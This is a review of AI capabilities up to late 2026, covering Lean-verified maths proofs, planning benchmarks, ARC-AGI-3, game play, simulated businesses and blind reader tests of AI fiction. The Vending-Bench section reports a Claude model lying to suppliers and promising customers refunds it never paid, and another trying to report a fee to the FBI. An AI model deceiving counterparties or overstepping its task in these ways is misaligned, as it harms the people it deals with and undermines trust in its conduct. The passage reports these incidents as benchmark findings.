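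About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never promised that the code would cover every main result. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but in mid-November many of them still hadn't been done.

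### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that makes the function zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that this real part is always exactly 1/2.

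One of the October papers had already proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians use a formula to estimate how many primes lie below a number x, and this result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the limit drops from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the 7/8 result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the full hypothesis.

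Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, which he had worked on with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, goes through Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, so nobody could have altered it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted every step. The communities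 declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalization to a family of related functions, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The same day, a mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by hand, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, Torres writes. People could at least read the draft and argue about its ideas, whereas they could be sure of Alpöge's proof before they understood it.

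Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. By his own account, reported by MoveTheNeedle.news, he began in an easier setting and then steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. An essential step near the end came from Claude. The proof is therefore evidence of what a frontier model and an expert can do together, while most of the October results are better evidence of what a model can do on its own. On the day he released the proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations than OpenAI's from September, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

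### Solving problems and choosing them

In all these cases, someone gave the model a target that mathematicians already valued. Choosing a good problem is a different skill, which involves guessing which question is within reach and which answer would change how people think about a subject. The Riemann hypothesis kept mathematicians busy for 167 years, and their failed attempts produced much of the number theory that the eventual proof draws on.

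Some mathematicians find the models' solutions inventive. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called two of the October proofs "deeply creative". Both use a trick from his own work, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. The model applied it to two problems that "could not be farther apart", where Sauer hadn't tried it.

A model also has to make choices within a problem, such as which answer to try to prove. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitably chosen table of answers. Most experts expected the answer to be no. The model proved that it is yes, so it first had to choose to pursue the less popular answer.

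The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The October release included a proof, with Lean code. In messages that Aaronson published, she called the proof's central construction completely new and bizarre, and said the paper was so badly written that it is "impossible to read it without AI help". Lean doesn't test whether a proof is well explained. She could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

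Others emphasise what people contribute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Aaronson expects people to find new uses for the ideas in the papers once they understand them, and wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson considers that position untenable because anyone may solve an open problem.

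In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but fear that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage. Someone still has to choose good definitions, because Lean's proof-checking kernel also accepts clumsy ones.

People also still decide which results matter. Mathematicians sorted the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems by significance, according to the company's *About FrontierMath*, so a model's score measures how well it solves problems that people consider important. To test whether a model can choose important problems itself, researchers could have it pose questions and ask mathematicians to rank these against their colleagues' questions without knowing which were which.

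## Planning in puzzles, games and simulated worlds

A plan, like a proof, is a series of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. But each step in a plan also changes the world, so an action that was possible before a step may not be possible after it. Researchers often test planning in small artificial worlds, where a program can calculate the exact effect of every action.

### A planning problem worked by hand

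A classical planning problem describes the world as a set of facts, called a state. It has an initial state, a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must already be true, and effects, which are facts it adds and deletes. If action *a* is possible in state *s*, the next state is

s′ = (s − deleted(a)) ∪ added(a)

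In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top of it; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; nothing is on orange |
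| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table with nothing on top of it; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; nothing is on red | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

A validator is a program that goes through a plan in this way. It checks the preconditions of each action, updates the state, and finally checks whether the goal is met. It would reject a plan that started by picking up orange, because yellow is on top of it. GPT-4's plan for this problem moved the red block to the table before stacking orange on it. Those two actions were unnecessary, but the plan was valid and counted as a success.

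### Changing the names

The web has many solved Blocksworld problems, so a model might produce a good plan from memory. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words: "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The first step of the plan above becomes "feast yellow from orange".

The new names don't affect a classical planner, a program that searches through possible states. A model that works from the stated rules should also be able to solve both versions, but one that relies on remembered solutions, or on what "stack" usually means, loses that help when the names change. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 106 ordinary problems but only three in the Mystery version.

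The new words can themselves be distracting, since "attack" suggests things unrelated to picking up a block, so some tests use random strings of letters instead.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group built PlanBench, concluded that language models don't plan at all. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that the models retrieve something similar to a plan from their training. They reasoned that a model can't be working out the answer because it spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is.

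Some researchers have argued that others confused knowledge about planning with planning itself. A model can write a sensible list of steps for a wedding, but nobody executes the list exactly as written, so conflicts between the steps go unnoticed.

They also argued that models can't fix their own plans by criticizing them. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. It was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and replaced it with a wrong one.

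They proposed letting the model suggest plans and having an outside program check them and return the errors, until a plan passes. Results on TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, support adding exact tools. The model has to plan a trip of several days that stays within a budget and meets other conditions, such as not repeating a restaurant. A plan that breaks any one condition counts as a failure. GPT-4 succeeded in 0.6% of cases. Hao, Chen and colleagues reported later that year that o1-preview succeeded about 10% of the time when it had all the information it needed. When a language model translated the requests into formal constraints and an exact solver found the plans, the success rate was 93.9%.

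Kambhampati's evidence was strong for the models of the time, but the argument about computation doesn't apply to a model that reasons at length in writing. Kambhampati's group knew this, and had found that asking models to write out their steps helped little. OpenAI then trained a model to reason this way, rather than just asking it to.

### What changed with o1

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, within a week of its release, on 600 problems with three to five blocks.

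| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Among the earlier models, Llama did best on the version with ordinary names. GPT-4 scored just 10% on the Mystery version even when the prompt explained how to translate it back, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary was not the models' only difficulty.

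o1-preview's success with random strings is hard to explain as recall, because the researchers had just generated them. But its planning was still fragile. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, even with ordinary names. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview recognized 27 of these and wrote a full but useless plan for 54.

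OpenAI's o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. There was little reason to use o1-preview for tasks that were easy to write in a planner's formal language.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

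The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point their written reasoning also became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a few moves in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. This may be because the web has fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle. The Apple researchers concluded that the models' reasoning didn't generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

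Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with a Claude model listed as co-author. He made three main objections:

- Large puzzles need more moves than a model can write within its output limit, and models sometimes said they were cutting the list short.
- Some of the river crossings were impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers, so the models got zero for failing to do something that can't be done.
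- Models could write a short program that prints every move for 15 discs, so they knew the method.

Lawsen was right about the river crossings, but the output limit explains much less of the models' failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The limit would matter from about 13 discs, but the models were already failing at ten. The program is also weak evidence of planning, because it has appeared in textbooks for decades. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

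*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) separated some of these causes in a new experiment. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, yet the models still began to fail at around eight discs. But when the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

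Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve the seven-disc puzzle in 53% of attempts, the eight-disc puzzle in 28% and the ten-disc puzzle in 0.6%. The Tower of Hanoi result would then reflect the models' reliability over long sequences. This wouldn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which remains the most interesting finding in the Apple paper.

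### Language models against classical planners

Newer models can follow much longer sequences. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight worlds from a planning competition. The tasks included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, an elevator serving hundreds of passengers, and Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. Each language model had one attempt per task, with no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The planners included LAMA, a standard comparison in this field, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition.

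Each task also had a second version in which random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on tasks with ordinary names but did much worse than LAMA when the names were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, beat LAMA on both. GPT-5 also produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps, longer than the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution that the 2025 models couldn't complete.

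Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised worlds, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks both in the worlds it recognized (97 instead of 104) and in the rest (134 instead of 141). If it had relied on memory, its score should have fallen less in the worlds it recognized, so recalling known puzzles doesn't seem to account for its success.

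Results varied widely between worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a world about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, where LAMA solved 15. In a world where planetary rovers must divide the work of collecting samples and taking pictures, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best when a task repeats the same pattern of actions. The classical planners use far less energy than the language models and often finish in seconds.

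Corrêa's test accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one. They used Blocksworld problems in which the blocks for a new tower are each buried in a different stack. The shortest plan then has

2 × (number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

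actions. If three targets have two, zero and three blocks on top of them, this comes to 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, while the classical planners failed at about 25. When the researchers disguised the problem as rewriting an abstract graph, Gemini began to fail at around 90.

The formula also explains how a language model could beat a classical planner. These problems need no search, because the solver can uncover each block and stack it, but a classical planner searches anyway and soon has too many possibilities to consider. When the researchers put two targets in each stack, so that the order of moves mattered more, Gemini's valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. Even the simpler results need caution, because the reported figures conflict. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that Gemini's successful plans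 were always the shortest possible, but they also report that about 58% of its plans succeeded and only 21% were the shortest possible.

Familiar names still help when a model's output is limited. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems and limited output to 2,048 tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with all the usual names to 40.0% with none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 60,000 reasoning tokens on Corrêa's disguised tasks, so the strongest models may make up for unfamiliar words by reasoning at length.

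### Games with unknown rules

A Blocksworld prompt states every rule and the goal, but ARC-AGI-3, the test without instructions mentioned earlier, gives the model neither. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can take up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, explains that the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Only actions count, not thinking, so a model that finishes a level by trying every button can still score poorly. The designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that a program couldn't beat any level after the first by luck. People can solve every game, most within a few minutes.

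Frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026, and the paper described highly efficient adaptation as far out of reach for machines. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
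| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

The second column comes from a complaint by OpenAI, which was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the model had solved open mathematical problems (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Its past actions and short notes remained available, but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

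OpenAI changed the software to keep the model's reasoning and to summarize old material instead of dropping it. In OpenAI's own comparison, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

Astra's near-perfect score reflects both the model and the software, or harness, around it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, but similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, and Astra also scored far above the earlier models with the standard harness. The standard harness doesn't seem fairer, since it discards the model's plan after every move, while human players can remember theirs.

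ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the lost memory lowers Astra's score. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted software, it scored above 98% at both settings, so the extra effort mostly made up for forgetting. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra kept track of each game by writing its rules in a private shorthand. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several moving parts, and noted which control changed each. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world like these. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result vindicating and impressive but asked how robust the ability is outside such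 games.

Which model took the top score on ARC-AGI-3 in November depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard software, reaching 79% according to Mowshowitz.

Much smaller systems can also do well if they keep good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built from an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The entry tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The eventual winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

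Practice on similar puzzles may still explain part of the progress. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colors, although the prompt hadn't explained the code. For the third test, the foundation tried to make the games unlike one another and unlike existing video games, and it keeps the scored games private. This makes memorizing solutions very difficult, but developers can still train models on thousands of other small games with hidden rules.

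### Long games and learning from defeat

Slay the Spire is a commercial card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower full of enemies. A card that helps now can weaken the deck an hour later, so short-sighted play eventually loses. Epoch AI has models play it by looking at the screen and clicking. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

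At the hardest setting, however, GPT-6.1 Sol won only 20% of runs and Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is almost ten years old and models were trained on a lot of text about it, so the researchers also used a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, compared with about 95% for top players. Knowledge of the original game can't fully explain the models' success, but the best human players still plan much better when the game allows few mistakes.

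Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with experience by having them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart wrote that Epoch AI saw little evidence that they do. This seems at odds with ARC-AGI-3, where models learn the rules of a game as they play. One possible reason is that ARC-AGI-3 games give clear feedback, since a button usually does the same thing each time, while a defeat in a long board game may be due to any of many decisions or to bad luck. The July result also predates GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

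### Simulated businesses

Success in a simulated business depends on staying organized for months of simulated time. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, gives a model $500 and a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee, none of which is hard on any one day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200. A person who tried the same task once ended with $844. But every model failed in some runs. Typically, a model would act as if an order had already arrived, fail to stock the machine and then misread the consequences. In one run, a Claude model treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so forgetting doesn't fully explain them.

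Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both kept the business going all year, which models from earlier in 2025 often couldn't. Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from lying to suppliers and promising customers refunds that it never paid. The score is the final bank balance, so dishonest profit counts the same as honest profit. These results don't show how long models can work on real jobs, where suppliers can make requests that the simulation's programmers didn't foresee.

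### Signs of planning inside a model

All these tests assess planning from a model's outputs. In a March 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular word or idea.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. The model's line ended in "rabbit". Its internal feature for "rabbit" was already active before it wrote the first word of that line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance instead of looking only one word ahead and finding a rhyme at the end.

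An active feature might not influence the text, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", although this didn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and was building the sentence towards it. This is good evidence that a system trained to predict the next token can aim at a later one. However, the later word was less than ten words away, so we can learn little from it about how a model keeps to a plan with a thousand steps.

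Other models may produce the same result without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test, which counts a model as planning only if changing an early signal alters both the later word and the words leading up to it. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also completed the rhyming task, but it seems to have improvised, since the researchers found no sign that it had chosen the rhyme in advance.

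## Writing compared blind by readers

A program can check whether a plan works, but researchers rely on readers to judge short stories. Two good stories about the same shipwreck may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no answer key to match them against. In a blind paired comparison, a reader sees two texts written to the same instructions, without the authors' names, and picks the better one. Researchers shuffle the order in case readers favor whichever text comes first.

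Picking the better of two texts is easier than grading each one, since one reader's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. But the result depends on whose writing the model's is compared with. A model might win most comparisons with hurried students but lose most with published novelists. The result also depends on the readers, who may want different things from a story.

A statistic called kappa measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

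κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who chose by flipping coins would agree on about half the pairs. If judges agree on 70%, kappa (κ) is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected from coin flips and 1 is perfect agreement. A low κ means that one reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, which may be because tastes differ rather than because the judges were careless.

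### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Each writer got 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, got the same instructions.

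The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages on which the test was based. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the copy to produce each passage from its description.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the excerpts, but no writer judged their own work. For writing quality, the judges saw only the human and AI excerpts. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. The table gives the odds ratios, with values above 1 favoring the AI, and the share of pairs the AI would win. The shares for fine-tuned models are the paper's predictions, and those for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

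| Comparison | Trained writers: odds ratio | AI wins | General readers: odds ratio | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The published odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the AI excerpt winning about 74% of pairs. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. At a 74% win rate, the AI excerpt's odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8.1, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. If the AI excerpt had won eight times as often as the human one, it would have won 89% of pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues make it easy to confuse the two measures when they describe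 the trained writers' verdict on prompted models as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work, since the writers chose the human excerpts less than three times as often as the AI excerpts.

General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' prose to the human writers', while the trained writers clearly preferred the human writers'. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa for quality was 0.08 (about 54% agreement if both choices are equally common), compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

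After the model was fine-tuned, the trained writers' agreement on quality rose to a kappa of 0.67, although they chose human and AI excerpts about equally often. They could evidently tell the excerpts apart, and they largely agreed on when to prefer the AI excerpt.

The two groups also gave different reasons for their preferences. General readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, syntax and characters' inner lives, according to the companion paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). It reports that the trained writers preferred human work in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI work in 62% when they were fine-tuned. Both figures are further from 50% than those in the table, possibly because the paper counted each pair by the majority vote of its three trained judges.

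Fine-tuning also made AI prose much harder to recognize. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher detection scores, and clichés explained only about 16% of that link.

The fine-tuned results depend on only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. The copy of the model that imitated Atwood was trained on all her books, while a human competitor was given 20 samples. The human writers were also imitating other authors' styles, and Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fabula* that writers see this as a contrived task because they mainly want to find a voice of their own. The experiment is good evidence that a model can imitate an author's style better than talented young writers can for a page or two, but that is a narrower skill than writing well.

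### Short passages and complete stories

In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, one in each pair by a person and the other by AI. Readers chose the one that "sounds better", according to the blog post *I might not be human, after all* (2026). SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* reports that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI passages.

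With so many readers, chance differences in who took part hardly affect the average, but the choice of passages affects it a lot. For example, an even split on four pairs and a 70–30 split on the fifth would average 54%. The Times had Claude itself pick a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that some of the human samples weren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them.

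A reader commenting on Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* argues that the quiz misses a weakness of models because its passages are too short. Models have difficulty controlling a narrative over a longer stretch, the reader says, but in a single paragraph AI prose is hard to distinguish and human prose has lost its context.

The newsletter argues that before judging quality, people guess which passage a person wrote, often wrongly, and then prefer that one. It cites a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people correctly identified whether a poem was written by a person or by AI only 46.6% of the time. This below-chance result suggests that readers noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem but mistook the simpler AI poems for human work.

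*Bot or not*, a Villanova University study published in 2026, partly tests this theory. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave each reader a story and told them, sometimes falsely, that it was written by a person or by ChatGPT. The published version had 1,682 readers and six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to a news report in the forum thread *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality*. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

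These readers were told who wrote each story and still rated the AI stories higher. Wrong guesses about authorship can't fully explain the preference, unless many readers disbelieved the labels. But there were three stories on each side, so one weak human story could account for much of the difference.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence also tested eight complete stories about demons, each roughly 350 words long. AI wrote four of them, and established novelists, including Lawrence and Robin Hobb, wrote the rest. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories did better on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

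In the essay *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a critic who read all eight stories closely thought that only one was competent, and that a person had written it. In the winning story, a demon in a suit the color of overripe plums licks condensation at a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets". The critic complained that these images don't add up to anything. In another AI story, a demon sitting on a desk bows so deeply that its tail sweeps letters to the floor, which is hard to picture. The description of the suit is a matter of taste, but the bow is a mistake that voters evidently forgave or missed. The critic was nearly as harsh about the novelists, and suggested that very short fiction needs different skills from novels.

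Some evidence about whole books comes from sales. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI sold less than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, prices and advertising, and a well-edited AI book might show no such signs. None of these tests has readers compare complete novels by late-2026 models with novels by people.

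### When readers know the author

Readers care whether a human wrote a story, and blind tests leave this out. In the Villanova study, telling people that a human had written a story raised its rating by about 3%.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans looked for the same effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to their abstract in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). Readers rated writing by ChatGPT, and some were told that AI had produced it. Disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

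In a smaller experiment, Todasco and Cesare (2026, *Know Your Author*) showed 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled as written by a person, labeled as written by AI, or with no author given. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but that doesn't contradict the larger studies. The gap between the human and AI labels was about 4%, similar to the effects in those studies, and an experiment of this size could reliably detect only larger effects.

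The label had a far stronger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes of writing when the story was labeled as human and six when it was labeled as AI. People who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, though this doesn't prove that the imagined work caused the enjoyment.

Telling readers that AI wrote a story lowers their ratings by about as much as the AI stories' advantage in the Villanova ratings. A publisher therefore can't assume that readers who prefer AI stories in a blind test would still prefer them if the cover said AI wrote them.

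### Sameness

A reader in a paired comparison normally sees one text from each side, so the test doesn't show whether a model keeps writing the same story. That repetition is a problem for an editor who receives fifty stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper, even though any one of them may be charming.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. A writer who wanted a fresh image would therefore gain little by switching to another company's model.

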